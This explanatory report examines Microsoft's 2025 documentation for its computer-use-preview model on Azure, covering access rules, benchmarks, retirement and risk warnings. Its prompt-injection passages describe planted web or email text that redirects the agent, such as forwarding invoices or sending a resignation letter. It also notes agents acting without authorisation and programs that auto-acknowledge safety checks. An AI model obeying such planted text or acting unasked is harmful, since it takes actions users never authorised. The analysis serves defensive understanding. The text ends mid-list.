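# Microsoft's 2025 documentation for computer-use-preview on Azure: access rules, risk warnings and customer duties

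## The model and the documents that described it

In March 2025 Microsoft began offering customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, an AI model that operates a computer using screenshots. A developer sends the model a screenshot and a task in ordinary language, and the model returns a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a certain point. OpenAI built the model and called it Computer-Using Agent (CUA). At the time OpenAI also used it in Operator, its own product for doing tasks on the web. Developers got the model under the name computer-use-preview. Microsoft uses "preview" to mean a release without a service-level agreement, and advises against using one in production.

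OpenAI presented its Computer-Using Agent (CUA) in January 2025. Microsoft announced the model for Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, on 11 March, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Azure AI Foundry Gets 'Computer-Using Agent' for Autonomous GUI Interaction* reported. Microsoft's own post, *Announcing the Responses API and Computer-Using Agent in Azure AI Foundry*, introduced the model together with the Responses API, the programming interface developers use to access it. The technical documentation followed on 25 March. Microsoft renamed the platform Microsoft Foundry in late 2025.

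Microsoft's *computer-use-preview* (2025), the model's entry in the company's catalogue, describes CUA as combining the vision of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model, with reasoning that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Because CUA works from pixels, it needs no special connection to the program it is operating. Microsoft brought the model to a second product in September 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing Computer Use tool (Preview) in Azure AI Foundry Agent Service* (2025) contrasts the new Computer Use tool with an older one in that product, Browser Automation, which parses the code of a web page and works only in a browser. Computer Use also works with desktop programs, including old ones that offer no interface for other software.

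Marco Casalaina, a Microsoft vice president, demonstrated the kind of task the company intended for the model. According to Visual Studio Magazine, the model worked on a Linux virtual machine, downloaded a shipping document from one website, entered its details into another and asked a person to confirm before the final submission. Microsoft said in its announcement that the model was less reliable outside the browser, and wrote in a later document that it might do poorly at editing code, writing long texts and making complex decisions.

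### How a task runs

The model cannot do anything on its own. It works in a loop with a program that the customer writes and runs, and the part of the interface that carries actions and screenshots between the two is the computer use tool. Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* contains a harmless example, a web search for "OpenAI news":

1. The customer's program sends a request. It contains the task (type the words, submit the search, stop when results appear), a screenshot of Bing's search page, the size of the display and the type of system, here Windows.
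2. The model returns a proposed action: type "OpenAI news".
3. The program types the words.
4. The program takes a new screenshot, with the words now in the search box, and sends it back.
5. The model proposes a click at the point 512, 384. The program clicks, takes a screenshot of the results and sends that too.
6. This time the model returns a line of text and no action. The program takes that as the end of the task.

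The sample uses three stored pictures instead of a real computer and shows the model whichever one should come next. The proposed click falls almost exactly in the middle of the 1026-by-769 display, and the C# version counts any click made after the typing as a click on the search button. The example is therefore good evidence of what the model and program send each other, but it provides no evidence of how accurately the model clicks.

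Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, the main how-to article, describes the same loop for a real browser. Its first request, "Check the latest AI news on bing.com", includes no image, so the model first proposes taking a screenshot. Each later request can include the identifier of the previous response, so the program does not have to resend the whole history.

The model proposes actions, and the customer's program carries them out. Microsoft writes in its announcement that CUA "can open applications, click buttons, fill out forms", but it specifies in the how-to article that "the model is never performing actions itself". The model outputs a short structured message that names an action and, for a click, gives a button and two coordinates. The article's sample code carries out these actions with Playwright, a library for driving web browsers, but the program adjusts some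 of them and skips others. It translates the model's names for keys into Playwright's names and moves any click that would land outside the window back to the edge. It does not support dragging, so when the model proposes a drag, the program prints a notice and skips it. The model can tell that nothing moved only from the next screenshot.

The customer therefore chooses the machine, the accounts logged in on it and the proposals the program carries out. Most of the duties in Microsoft's documents follow from this arrangement.

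### What the benchmark scores meant

Microsoft's catalogue entry gives three success rates for CUA: 38.1% on OSWorld, 58.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager. WebArena and WebVoyager test tasks on websites, while OSWorld covers the use of a whole computer. The OSWorld score is the lowest, which fits Microsoft's remark about work outside the browser. In March 2025 the company could present these figures as the state of the art, but they no longer are.

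OSWorld tests AI systems on tasks in a working Ubuntu Linux computer, using a script to check whether the machine ended up in the right state. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the tasks and found them realistic but mostly simple for people, typically one part of a larger job in a popular open-source application. When the benchmark appeared in April 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best AI system completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. CUA's score of 38.1% was about three times that first AI result and roughly half the human rate.

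The benchmark's makers released a corrected edition in July 2025, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), and computer-use-preview scored lower on it. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the model at 26.0% with a limit of 15 steps per task, 31.3% with 50 steps and 30.5% with 100. These results suggest that the catalogue figure of 38.1% was near the top of what a customer could have expected, and that allowing the model more than 50 steps did not improve its score. They don't show that the catalogue figure was wrong, because the tasks had changed and the set-up may have too.

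The highest score on that board, which Yutori last updated on 7 August 2026, is 90.2%, for Intelligence-Indeed Agent. It is a framework built around one or more models, and it can run code as well as click. The best single model working from the screen alone, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%. That is the fairest score to compare with computer-use-preview's 31.3%, but the comparison is imperfect because, as Epoch AI points out, the maintainers kept changing tasks, and fixing broken ones can make models look as if they had improved.

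Because scores were that high, the benchmark's makers moved on to a harder test. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One recent model used an average of 318 tool calls on them, against about 30 in the original OSWorld. The best system listed by Steel.dev fully completes 32.0% of the workflows, while scores that give credit for partial work exceed 75%. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra is probably a partial-credit score. None of these scores can be compared with the 38.1% in Microsoft's catalogue.

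### Prompt injection

A computer-use model receives its instructions in the same form as everything else it reads, as text or pictures of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing an instruction in material the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user.

A user might ask the model for the delivery date on a supplier's web page that also contains a line telling any AI assistant to first open the user's mailbox and forward the latest invoice to a certain address. A human clerk would find the line odd and ignore it. The model gets both the date and the planted line in a single screenshot, and nothing in the image distinguishes the information from the attack. The attacker does not need access to the customer's systems, because the planted text can be in an email, shared document or advertisement that appears on the screen.

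A prompt injection may make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can do more harm through a model whose output becomes clicks, because those clicks act on whatever accounts are open. In the transparency note that covers the model, Microsoft calls screenshots "untrusted by nature" and lists malware downloads, leaked passwords and fraudulent payments as possible results. According to the catalogue entry, CUA "is designed to identify and ignore prompt injections on websites", and the service can also attach a warning, called a safety check, to a proposed action. Microsoft still tells developers in the note to defend against such attacks themselves.

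### The documents and other evidence

Microsoft covered the model in seven main documents, two of which have a much broader scope. The transparency note covers the whole range of OpenAI models on Azure, with a few passages on computer use. The Limited Access page, which explains Microsoft's policy of requiring registration and approval for certain AI services, also covers synthetic voices and face recognition.

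| Document | Date | Readers | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement post | 11 March 2025 | Businesses and developers | Presents the model and its safeguards |
| How-to article | First version 25 March 2025; later copy 8 December 2025 | Developers writing the program | Explains the loop, the code and the safety checks |
| Models page | Entry added 25 March 2025 | Developers choosing a model | Lists regions, size limits and the access rule |
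| Catalogue entry | Last updated March 2025 | Customers comparing models | Gives origin, scores and built-in safeguards |
| Transparency note | Copies of 26 April 2025 and 22 April 2026 | Those who build with the models | Sets out intended uses, limits and risks |
| Limited Access page | Copy of 17 July 2025 | Customers of restricted services | Explains registration and eligibility |
| Agent Service article | Copy of 3 May 2026 | Developers using Microsoft's agent platform | Gives setup steps, warnings and sample code |

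The last article belongs to Foundry Agent Service, Microsoft's platform for running agents, to which the company added computer use on 16 September 2025.

Microsoft kept editing the documentation, so the date of each copy matters. A developer who publishes as autotaker runs an automated log of changes to the Azure documentation. *Diff Insight Report* (autotaker, 2025) reproduces the lines that Microsoft added on 25 March. According to the log, Microsoft had revised the how-to article and added an animated demonstration by 27 March. In the first version, the sample code for the second request called the tool "computer-preview" instead of "computer_use_preview", the name used in the first request, and lacked a comma that Python requires. Neither error appears in the December copy. The transparency note changed more slowly. Its description of the model's inputs and outputs is the same in the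 April 2025 text, which survives on an unofficial mirror, as it is a year later.

The documents also give different figures for the model's context window, the number of tokens (small units of text and image) it could take in at once. The models page lists 8,192 tokens, with a maximum output of 1,024, while the catalogue lists 131,072, sixteen times as much. Microsoft did not explain the difference in either place, though it would matter to a developer planning a long task with many screenshots.

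Microsoft's documentation is good evidence of what the company told customers on a given day, but weaker evidence of what it did. Some evidence of that comes from scattered posts by people trying to get access. In *Azure OpenAI Responses API with computer-use-preview*, Andersen (2025) reported an error saying that the model could not be found, and a Microsoft moderator answered that registration came first. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?*, an Azure customer reported receiving a retirement notice but finding no matching plan in the documentation. Such posts can show what happened to individual customers, but not what share of applicants Microsoft approved, and people whose applications went smoothly have little reason to post.

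The interface and the sample code are more reliable evidence, because anyone can read what a program must send and what the sample does when a warning arrives. They do not show what customers' own programs did.

Tests come closest to the model's actual behaviour, but they cover only chosen tasks under a chosen scoring rule, and the scoring is less accurate than the precise figures imply. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, mostly because the scoring script had rejected a valid solution. A score for the end result also doesn't show how a system got there. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5, which scores 83.4% on OSWorld, scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro. The steps matter for safety because an agent can finish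 its task and still have clicked on something nobody authorised.

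## Who could get access, and for how long

According to the December 2025 copy of Microsoft's how-to article, Azure subscribers had to register before they could use computer-use-preview, and Microsoft would decide whether to grant access based on "Microsoft's eligibility criteria". Customers already approved for another restricted model still had to apply for this one.

Microsoft was more lenient with GPT-5, a newer and more capable model. It also required registration for GPT-5, but waived the requirement for anyone who already had access to o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model (Microsoft, 2025). Customers could use three other versions of GPT-5 without registering. The separate application for computer-use-preview suggests that Microsoft was screening for something specific to computer use, though it didn't explain what.

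### From the form to a working model

An applicant had to go through four steps:

1. The customer filled in an application form for computer-use-preview.
2. Microsoft reviewed the application.
3. After approval, the customer created a deployment, a named instance of the model inside the customer's own Azure OpenAI resource.
4. The customer's program sent its requests to that deployment.

The model could be deployed only in East US 2, Sweden Central or South India. An approved customer whose Azure OpenAI resource was in another region had to create a new resource in one of these three before using the model.

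When Microsoft added computer use to its Agent Service in September 2025, developers still had to submit the form to get access to the model. In a comment in that release's sample code, Microsoft warned them that using the model "currently requires approval" and sent them to the how-to article.

### Limited Access and managed customers

The application form came under Microsoft's Limited Access policy. In the July 2025 copy, Microsoft restricted the services on its list to managed customers, meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team. Applicants had to choose an intended use from the options on the form, and approval covered only that use. Microsoft rejected forms sent from personal email addresses. It promised an answer within 5 to 10 business days but warned that some reviews took longer. It also reserved the right to require customers to reverify their information later.

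A small company that had signed up for Azure online could still submit the form, and Microsoft would contact it about "any opportunities to join an eligibility program". But it could not ask to become a managed customer, because Microsoft was not accepting such requests.

It is less clear how strictly Microsoft applied these rules to computer-use-preview. The July 2025 page doesn't mention the model by name, and it still contained instructions for a June 2023 deadline. It also listed all of Azure OpenAI as a Limited Access service, although by September Microsoft was offering some GPT-5 models without registration. The page is good evidence of Microsoft's general approach, but it does not prove that Microsoft turned away every applicant without an account team.

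Microsoft never published the access criteria for the model itself. The how-to article did not indicate whether reviewers considered a company's size, security arrangements, planned use or history with Microsoft. The March 2025 announcement was no clearer, stating that enterprise customers would "soon gain access" but also that developers could start building with CUA "right away".

By June 2026 Microsoft had reversed the general rule. Its policy for the models it sells through Azure made all Azure customers eligible by default and required registration only for customers who wanted a model designated Limited Access or wanted to weaken the content filters or abuse monitoring. The policy still explicitly required customers who wanted to change filters or monitoring to work with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. For Limited Access models, it referred only to criteria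 "determined by Microsoft", which gave applicants even less information than the 2025 page did.

### What applicants reported

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have published how many customers applied for the model, how many got access or how long they waited. The remaining evidence is a handful of forum posts.

The clearest case on the Azure side is Andersen's. In May 2025, Andersen's request failed with the code "model_not_found", although other models were working. The message didn't mention registration, and an approved customer who had forgotten to create a deployment could presumably have received it too. Andersen found the registration form about twelve hours later, before Microsoft's moderator replied. The access restriction had worked, but the error message explained it badly. The thread ends without showing whether Andersen's application succeeded.

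OpenAI also restricted access for developers who came to it directly. Its *New tools for building agents* (2025) offered the model as a research preview to "select developers" in usage tiers 3 to 5, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A developer's tier depends largely on past payments. Reaching tier 3 did not guarantee access, and OpenAI offered no application form.

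Developers on OpenAI's forum found it hard to predict who would get access. In *Access to computer-use model*, one developer in tier 3 had no access and had contacted support without success, while another in the same tier had received the model immediately. In *What are criterias to access the `computer-use-preview` besides tier 3 api?*, a developer had paid to reach tier 3 mainly for this model and still could not use it two weeks later. A participant in *How do I know if I have access to 'computer-use-preview'?* quoted OpenAI's support bot as saying access to such models was "typically limited and invitation-based". That is weak evidence of company policy, since support bots make mistakes, but it fits the other reports.

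Azure customers could apply through a form and were told how long they would wait, while OpenAI's customers could see prices but had no way to apply. Neither group could find out the criteria for approval.

### What the gate could and could not do

The approval requirement applied to one model, computer-use-preview, and not to web automation on Azure as a whole. In its September 2025 comparison of Agent Service tools, Microsoft listed Computer Use as working only with that model and Browser Automation as working with most of the models the service supported. A customer without approval could still build an agent that opened websites and carried out several steps in a row if they supplied a Playwright resource to run the browser and had access to a supported model.

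Browser Automation could not fully replace computer-use-preview because it couldn't operate desktop programs and, according to Microsoft's table, didn't let users see what was happening. But many of the harms people fear from computer use, such as a fraudulent payment or a message sent to the wrong person, can happen entirely inside a browser. For those harms, the access restriction on computer-use-preview left a similar capability available through Browser Automation.

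Customers could also reach OpenAI's model through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no programming. When computer use reached public preview there, Microsoft let customers with US-based environments add it to their agents directly. By March 2026, Microsoft was listing OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models customers could select for the tool. Access may have differed because Copilot Studio offers a browser hosted by Microsoft, whereas an Azure developer receives raw actions and can connect them to anything, but Microsoft did not give this reason. The existence of two routes makes it harder to read the Azure form as a judgement that the model was too dangerous for general release.

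There is still a reasonable case for restricting access. OpenAI described the model as "not yet highly reliable" for automating tasks on operating systems, and a slow release limits the damage while a company learns how a product fails. Registration also links each user to an organisation and a declared purpose. If a customer registers to process invoices and then uses the model to open thousands of fake accounts, Microsoft can point to a breach of the terms without having to show that the accounts harmed anyone. This probably deters deliberate misuse, especially by people who would rather stay anonymous.

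The approval requirement protects much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need Microsoft's approval. Screening helps only if it selects customers who isolate the machine and keep a person watching, and nothing in the published process shows that Microsoft checked for either. Approval alone did not make an honest customer with a careless set-up any less exposed.

By favouring companies with account teams, the access rule also shut out small developers and probably many independent researchers, who might have found the model's faults sooner. Microsoft published neither its criteria nor its approval figures, so outsiders can't judge whether the screening selected careful customers or merely large ones. The screening was likely better at establishing who was using the model than at making that use safe.

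### How access ended

Approval gave customers access to a product with a short guaranteed life. Under the rules of July 2025, Microsoft set an earliest retirement date for each preview model at launch, between 90 and 120 days ahead. After retirement, every request to the model returns an error. For computer-use-preview, Microsoft kept moving the date:

| Date of the statement | Where it appeared | Retirement date on Azure |
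|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | Microsoft's table, as logged by autotaker | No earlier than 11 June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Table by Microsoft | No earlier than 1 September 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Customer's post in *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?* | 14 January, later changed to April |
| April 2026 | Table by Microsoft, on an unofficial mirror | No earlier than 14 April 2026 |
| June 2026 | Schedule by Microsoft | Model no longer listed |

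The original date was exactly three months after the version date of 11 March 2025, and the model stayed available for at least ten months beyond it. Such extensions were normal. In its May 2026 lifecycle policy, Microsoft said it sometimes keeps a preview model running until a suitable replacement exists, then gives at least 30 days' notice before moving customers to the replacement or shutting the model down. Businesses therefore had to plan for a deadline that might be a month away or most of a year away. The replacement column was still empty in the April 2026 table.

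By then Microsoft had already rewritten the how-to article for a successor model. *Computerverwendung in Azure OpenAI (klassisch)*, the German edition as it stood in May 2026, covers GPT-5.4 and no longer lists the three regions. The access rule is the same apart from the model's name, and an April copy of Microsoft's English text confirms this. Customers must register, Microsoft applies its own criteria, and approval for other restricted models doesn't count. Read literally, the rule required customers already approved for computer-use-preview to apply again to keep doing the same work.

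That customer also had to change the program. The old model proposed one action at a time, while GPT-5.4 returns a list of actions to carry out in order, and the sample response leaves the old single-action field empty. The tool also has a new name in the request. Microsoft's lifecycle policy allows automatic upgrades of preview deployments where the replacement is compatible, and gives a different interface as an example of a change that would prevent one. An automatic upgrade to GPT-5.4 was therefore unlikely.

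The registration requirement had now outlasted the preview. GPT-5.4 was a general-purpose model and was generally available, a status Microsoft considers ready for production, so the requirement covered much more than clicking and typing. Microsoft had not updated all its pages, and in its Agent Service article of 3 May 2026 it still told developers to register for computer-use-preview.

OpenAI's own shutdown of the model is easier to date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced it on 22 April 2026 and carried it out on 23 July. Customers had three months' notice, much longer than the two weeks OpenAI gives as an example for preview models. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the substitute, a later model than the one in Microsoft's article.

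It is uncertain when Azure retired computer-use-preview. OpenAI's retirement date doesn't settle the question, because Microsoft keeps its own schedule and, as a participant in the forum thread pointed out, had already shut off models that OpenAI still offered. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule lists two audio models for retirement on 23 July, the day OpenAI shut down the same versions, but it doesn't list computer-use-preview. If Microsoft had planned to keep the model until July, the schedule should have included it. Azure most likely retired it between mid-April and June 2026.

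Microsoft's separate list of retired models, also from June 2026, is only weak evidence against this. It omits computer-use-preview, but the list was incomplete. It also omits o1-mini, an OpenAI model that was in the July 2025 table of current models but not in the April 2026 one. The catalogue entry for computer-use-preview was still online in June 2026, but this shows little because Microsoft had last updated it in March 2025.

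In May 2026, Microsoft still required registration to use GPT-5.4 for computer use, and its June policy allowed it to require registration for any model. Microsoft often rewrote these pages, so the requirement may have changed by December.

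## What the warnings said and what customers had to do

Customers approved for access could read about the model's risks in Microsoft's transparency note for Azure OpenAI. Microsoft expanded the note's passage on computer use between April 2025 and April 2026, and the additions covered some of the most serious risks.

### The risks in the note

The simplest risk is an ordinary mistake. In the April 2026 version, Microsoft warns that the model may do something unintended because it misreads the interface, has unclear instructions or meets an unexpected situation. Suppose a clerk asks it to change a customer's address and the database contains two people called Maria Lopez. The model might change the wrong record and report that it has finished. Mistakes can do more harm when an agent can delete things. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware*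 mentions a user who reported that Google's Antigravity, a coding tool built around AI agents, had deleted the contents of an entire drive after getting a system command wrong. Antigravity is a different kind of product and the story rests on one person's account, but a model that controls a mouse can also delete files.

The model may also act without explicit authorisation even when it understands the screen perfectly. Microsoft writes that this may happen "in some limited circumstances", which it doesn't specify, and gives sending communications as an example. A manager might ask for a draft reply to a complaint, and the model might send it. According to the Microsoft catalogue entry, OpenAI trained the model to ask before finishing a task with outside effects, though in OpenAI's tests the first Operator model asked only 92% of the time.

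Text on the screen can mislead the model as well. CyberScoop described a hypothetical attack that OpenAI used to demonstrate the problem in another agent. An attacker emails the user instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the resignation instead. Microsoft's warning also covers text that is just confusing. An internal help page might tell staff to clear the old entries before importing new ones, and a model that opened the page only to look up a file format might clear them. The page isn't malicious, so a filter looking for malicious instructions could easily miss it.

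The damage depends on which accounts the model can reach. Microsoft warns that unintended commands could compromise browsers, computers and accounts, including financial and enterprise systems, and could also harm other users. For example, an employee might have the model collect prices from suppliers' websites in their everyday browser, which is also logged in to the payroll system. An instruction planted in a price list could then make the model act in the payroll system. On a machine with no open accounts, the same attack might do little more than produce a wrong price list.

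Finally, it can be hard to find out why an agent did something. An agent sorting support requests might close one as a duplicate, and the supervisor who gets the complaint would have a list of clicks and some screenshots. The model can also return a summary of its reasoning, but the one in the sample response in Microsoft's how-to article reads, in full, "Exploring 'File' menu option," which describes what the model was doing but very little about why. Microsoft acknowledges in the note that this makes an agent's actions harder to trust and verify.

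### How the warnings changed

The copy of the note from 26 April 2025 seems to have been current, since it covers o3, o4-mini and GPT-image-1, which OpenAI released that month. In it, Microsoft already warned of mistakes, unauthorised actions and decisions that are hard to trace, and recommended evaluating the model only in isolated containers. The copy lacked the boxed warning at the top, which covers misleading text and exposed accounts and recommends virtual machines (computers simulated in software that a customer can cut off from everything else). It also lacked the paragraph in which Microsoft tells developers to defend against attacks and treat screenshots as untrusted.

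Microsoft discussed prompt injection elsewhere in the April 2025 note, in its general advice for all the models. It told customers to log inputs and outputs, mark off user input clearly, give the model no more access than it needs and isolate it from critical systems. But this advice was about data a developer retrieves or uploads, so readers had to infer that it also applied to screenshots of web pages.

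Microsoft must have known about the risk of prompt injection, but left it out of the part of the note where a computer-use developer was most likely to look. Its how-to article described checks against prompt injection from the first day, and the developer Simon Willison noticed a warning about it in OpenAI's documentation when he wrote about the tool's launch.

Microsoft made the additions that fixed this between 26 April 2025 and 22 April 2026, and I think, with only modest confidence, that it did so before mid-September 2025. On 16 September 2025, in its post introducing computer use in Agent Service, Microsoft warned of "significant security and privacy risks, including prompt injection attacks" and referred readers to the transparency note for details. The note's boxed warning uses the first half of that phrase almost word for word, which suggests that the box existed by then, but Microsoft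 could also have written the post first and reused the wording.

The how-to article, which developers needed to write their programs, doesn't carry the boxed warning in any of the dated copies. As autotaker's log shows, the first version, dated 25 March 2025, explained the safety checks but didn't recommend an isolated machine. Microsoft made that recommendation in a separate article on the Responses API, next to the Playwright sample. It strongly recommended a low-privilege virtual machine and told developers to run the sample only in a test environment, have a person confirm decisions and keep sensitive data away from the model.

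By December 2025 Microsoft had moved the sample and its cautions into the how-to article. It still presented the cautions as being about demonstration code, so a developer who wrote a program from scratch could reasonably have thought they didn't apply. A copy from April 2026, *Computer Use in Azure OpenAI (classic)*, also opens without the warning box. Unless Microsoft added the box and removed it between copies, the article never had it.

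| Date of copy | Document | Warning about computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | Announcement | Strongly recommends human oversight for sensitive operations |
| 25 March 2025 | How-to article | No box; explains the safety checks |
| 27 March 2025 | Responses API article | Cautions about the sample code |
| 26 April 2025 | Transparency note | Several risks; no box and nothing on untrusted screenshots |
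| 16 September 2025 | Agent Service announcement | Labelled warning that names prompt injection |
| 8 December 2025 | How-to article | No box; cautions about the sample code |
| 22 April 2026 | Transparency note | Boxed warning and passage on untrusted screenshots |
| 3 May 2026 | Agent Service article | Two boxed warnings |

The Agent Service article also lists a virtual machine or sandbox as a prerequisite. Developers using the same model could therefore see quite different warnings, depending on which product's instructions they read.

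### What Microsoft advised

Most of the customer's duties in the transparency note are advice. Microsoft writes that customers should "avoid" or "consider" something, or "recommends" a precaution. It calls the companion guidance on responsible use "technical recommendations". The advice specific to computer use barely changed between the two versions, except that Microsoft recommended virtual machines more strongly.

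Sandboxing is the most useful precaution because it limits the damage even when the model fails. If the model follows a planted instruction on a machine with no passwords, private files or open accounts, the attacker gains little. Customers had to build the sandbox themselves. In March 2025 Microsoft was still evaluating whether to connect the model to Windows 365 and Azure Virtual Desktop, its services for hosted computers.

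An agent usually needs some access to do useful work. To update customer records, for example, it has to log in to a database of sensitive information. A company can follow the strict version of the advice while testing, but probably not afterwards. The general advice to restrict access to the minimum is more practical. Under that advice, the company would give the agent its own account, which could edit addresses but not export the database or open anyone's email.

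Microsoft also advised against using the model where actions are irreversible or highly consequential, including sending email, changing or deleting important files, making financial transactions, dealing directly with outside services and granting access to critical systems. This seems to conflict with the uses that Microsoft recommends in the same document, such as filling in web forms, handling customer service requests and updating HR records. Read literally, the advice would rule out Microsoft's own shipping demonstration, in which the model dealt with an outside service by entering details on another company's site. It makes more sense as advice not to let the model take such steps alone.

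That makes human approval very important. In the note, Microsoft suggests that customers consider controls for reviewing and approving actions "in a timely manner", and ways to repair the damage when something goes wrong. In the Agent Service article, it is firmer and tells developers to review each iteration and action. Reviewing every click in a long task can take as long as doing the task by hand, so a company will want to review only the important ones. But the customer's program receives a proposal such as a left click at 512, 384, which doesn't show whether the button there opens a menu or sends a payment. The program needs another way to identify the button, or a person has to look at the screen.

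Customers could reduce the number of such decisions by setting limits in advance. Microsoft recommends defining which actions the model may take, which it may not and which need explicit authorisation, as well as the environments where it should work. A company with an expenses agent might let it type in the finance system, require approval before it submits anything and forbid it from using email.

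Microsoft leaves customers to enforce the limits. Writing them into the model's instructions is the weakest method, because planted text can try to override those instructions. Blocking all unapproved websites at the network level is much stronger. Microsoft also writes in the note that Computer Use "operates only within authorized workflows and domains", but the model can propose a click anywhere on the screen, so this is true only if the customer's program or network blocks anything outside those limits.

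The last piece of advice is to give users information before, during and after the model acts, so they understand what it is doing, where to step in and how to fix problems. A customer can do much of this by showing the plan and keeping the screenshots, but can't supply reasons that the model did not output.

### What was binding

Customers' obligations came from the code of conduct, the terms of service and their registration, and Microsoft used mandatory wording for them. In the April 2025 note, it wrote that its AI services "may not be used in ways prohibited in applicable terms of service" and codes of conduct. By April 2026 it also stated that all customers "must comply" with its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, though this appeared in a caution about GPT-5.4 and explicit content. The note alone did not show which of its recommendations the code or the terms also made compulsory.

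In April 2025 Microsoft told customers that trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its o-series models "violates" the Acceptable Use Policy and could lead to limited access. A year later, Microsoft had widened the statement to cover any use that creates a security exploit or tries to evade a protection on a model, and changed the possible penalty to suspension. It isn't obvious how this applies to a program that automatically acknowledges every safety check. Such a program defeats the purpose of the checks, but the interface accepts its acknowledgements.

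The preview terms mostly limited what Microsoft owed the customer. The Agent Service article refers customers to Microsoft's supplemental terms for previews, but it only recommends against production use. A company could still run its invoices through the model, with no guarantee that the service would stay up.

Approval for a single declared use set a firmer limit, though in the note Microsoft only "encourages" customers to use the models as approved in their registration form. A company approved to process invoices would go outside its approved use if it had the model sort job applications, even in a perfectly isolated sandbox. Processing invoices on the finance director's own laptop would be within the approved use, although it would ignore Microsoft's main safety advice.

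### "With confidence"

In its March 2025 announcement, Microsoft took a different tone, writing that organisations could "deploy AI-powered automation with confidence" by combining the model's safeguards with Azure's compliance and governance tools. It said the model would refuse harmful tasks, ask for confirmation before irreversible ones and restrict high-risk actions such as financial transactions. It also said that Microsoft would filter content and monitor execution, and that both automated systems and people would look for unusual behaviour.

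One paragraph earlier, Microsoft had strongly recommended human oversight for sensitive operations because of the model's "current reliability level". It also acknowledged new risks from misuse, unintended actions and attacks. A careful reader would therefore have taken the confidence Microsoft expressed in the announcement as conditional on human supervision.

The announcement's claims are hard to reconcile with what Microsoft wrote later. Two weeks after the announcement, its models page called computer-use-preview "experimental", as recorded in autotaker's log, which doesn't describe something to deploy at scale. The announcement presented restrictions on financial transactions as a safeguard, but in the later note Microsoft told developers to defend against fraudulent transactions. Both can be true, because a safeguard may work most of the time but not always. But Microsoft gave no failure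 rates in the announcement, and a business would have needed them to decide how much supervision to pay for.

### Who should carry the risk

In November 2025 there was a public argument about such warnings for a different Microsoft product, Copilot Actions, an agent that operates programs and files on a person's own PC. According to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), the company began rolling it out on 17 November to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of its software. In its support page for Windows agents, *Experimental Agentic Features*, Microsoft warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported that the company told people to enable the feature only if they understood the security implications.

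The It's FOSS article *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware* objected that Microsoft was shipping a feature that attackers could trick into installing malware, and noted that users had to acknowledge a warning before turning it on. HotHardware was more worried about scale, because Windows runs on hundreds of millions of PCs and any hallucination by an agent could make someone lose their data.

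These complaints also bear on who is responsible if a user accepts the warning and later loses files to a planted instruction. Microsoft can say it warned them. But the user had to judge the chance of an attack they might never see, on a model they couldn't inspect, so their acceptance of the risk is poor evidence that they understood it.

Microsoft had set out its case before these articles criticised it. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published in October, explained that the agent could use a person's apps and data once that person had granted access. On the support page, Microsoft committed to security and privacy controls, clear guidance and "appropriate guardrails", so that customers could explore the features confidently. The warning was therefore only one of several protections. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks* described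 how the feature was off by default, only an administrator could enable it, and the agent worked in a contained space with its own limited profile. This is a reasonable defence as far as it goes, since people who never turned the feature on were not exposed to it.

The argument only partly applies to computer-use-preview. Azure customers were organisations that had developers and had applied for the model, so they were better placed than home users to understand a warning about prompt injection. But they had to build their own contained workspace, whereas Microsoft supplied one on Windows.

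Whether it was fair to put this responsibility on customers depends on what each side could control. The customer chose the machine, the accounts and when a person had to approve an action, so it makes sense to hold the customer responsible for those choices. But a customer could not retrain the model to ignore planted text or to ask before pressing Send. Only OpenAI and Microsoft could make those failures rarer, and warning customers about them did not do that.

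## How the safety checks worked and what tests of the model found

OpenAI and Microsoft did supply one protection that worked while the model was running: the safety checks that the service could attach to a proposed action. Microsoft describes three of them in its how-to article:

- **Malicious instructions:** the service looks in the screenshot for content that might change the model's behaviour.
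- **Irrelevant domain:** the service compares the address of the current web page with the conversation so far, and warns if the site seems unrelated to the task.
- **Sensitive domain:** the service warns if the address belongs to a site it treats as sensitive.

The two domain checks need the page address, which the customer's program sends in an optional field called "current_url". If the program leaves it out, only the screenshot check can work. The basic request in Microsoft's article omits the field, so a developer who copies it gets only one of the three checks. Desktop programs have no page address, so a customer who runs the model in an old accounting program, for example, also has only the screenshot check.

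Microsoft's article doesn't list the sensitive sites or explain how the service determines relevance, so a developer can't tell in advance which pages will trigger a warning.

### What happens to a flagged click

Microsoft's example has the model propose a left click at the point 135, 193. The same response contains a list of pending safety checks with one entry, which has an identifier, the code "malicious_instructions" and a sentence asking for acknowledgement. A careful program would then do the following:

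1. The program holds the click and shows the warning to a person.
2. The person looks at the screen and decides whether the model is still doing the task.
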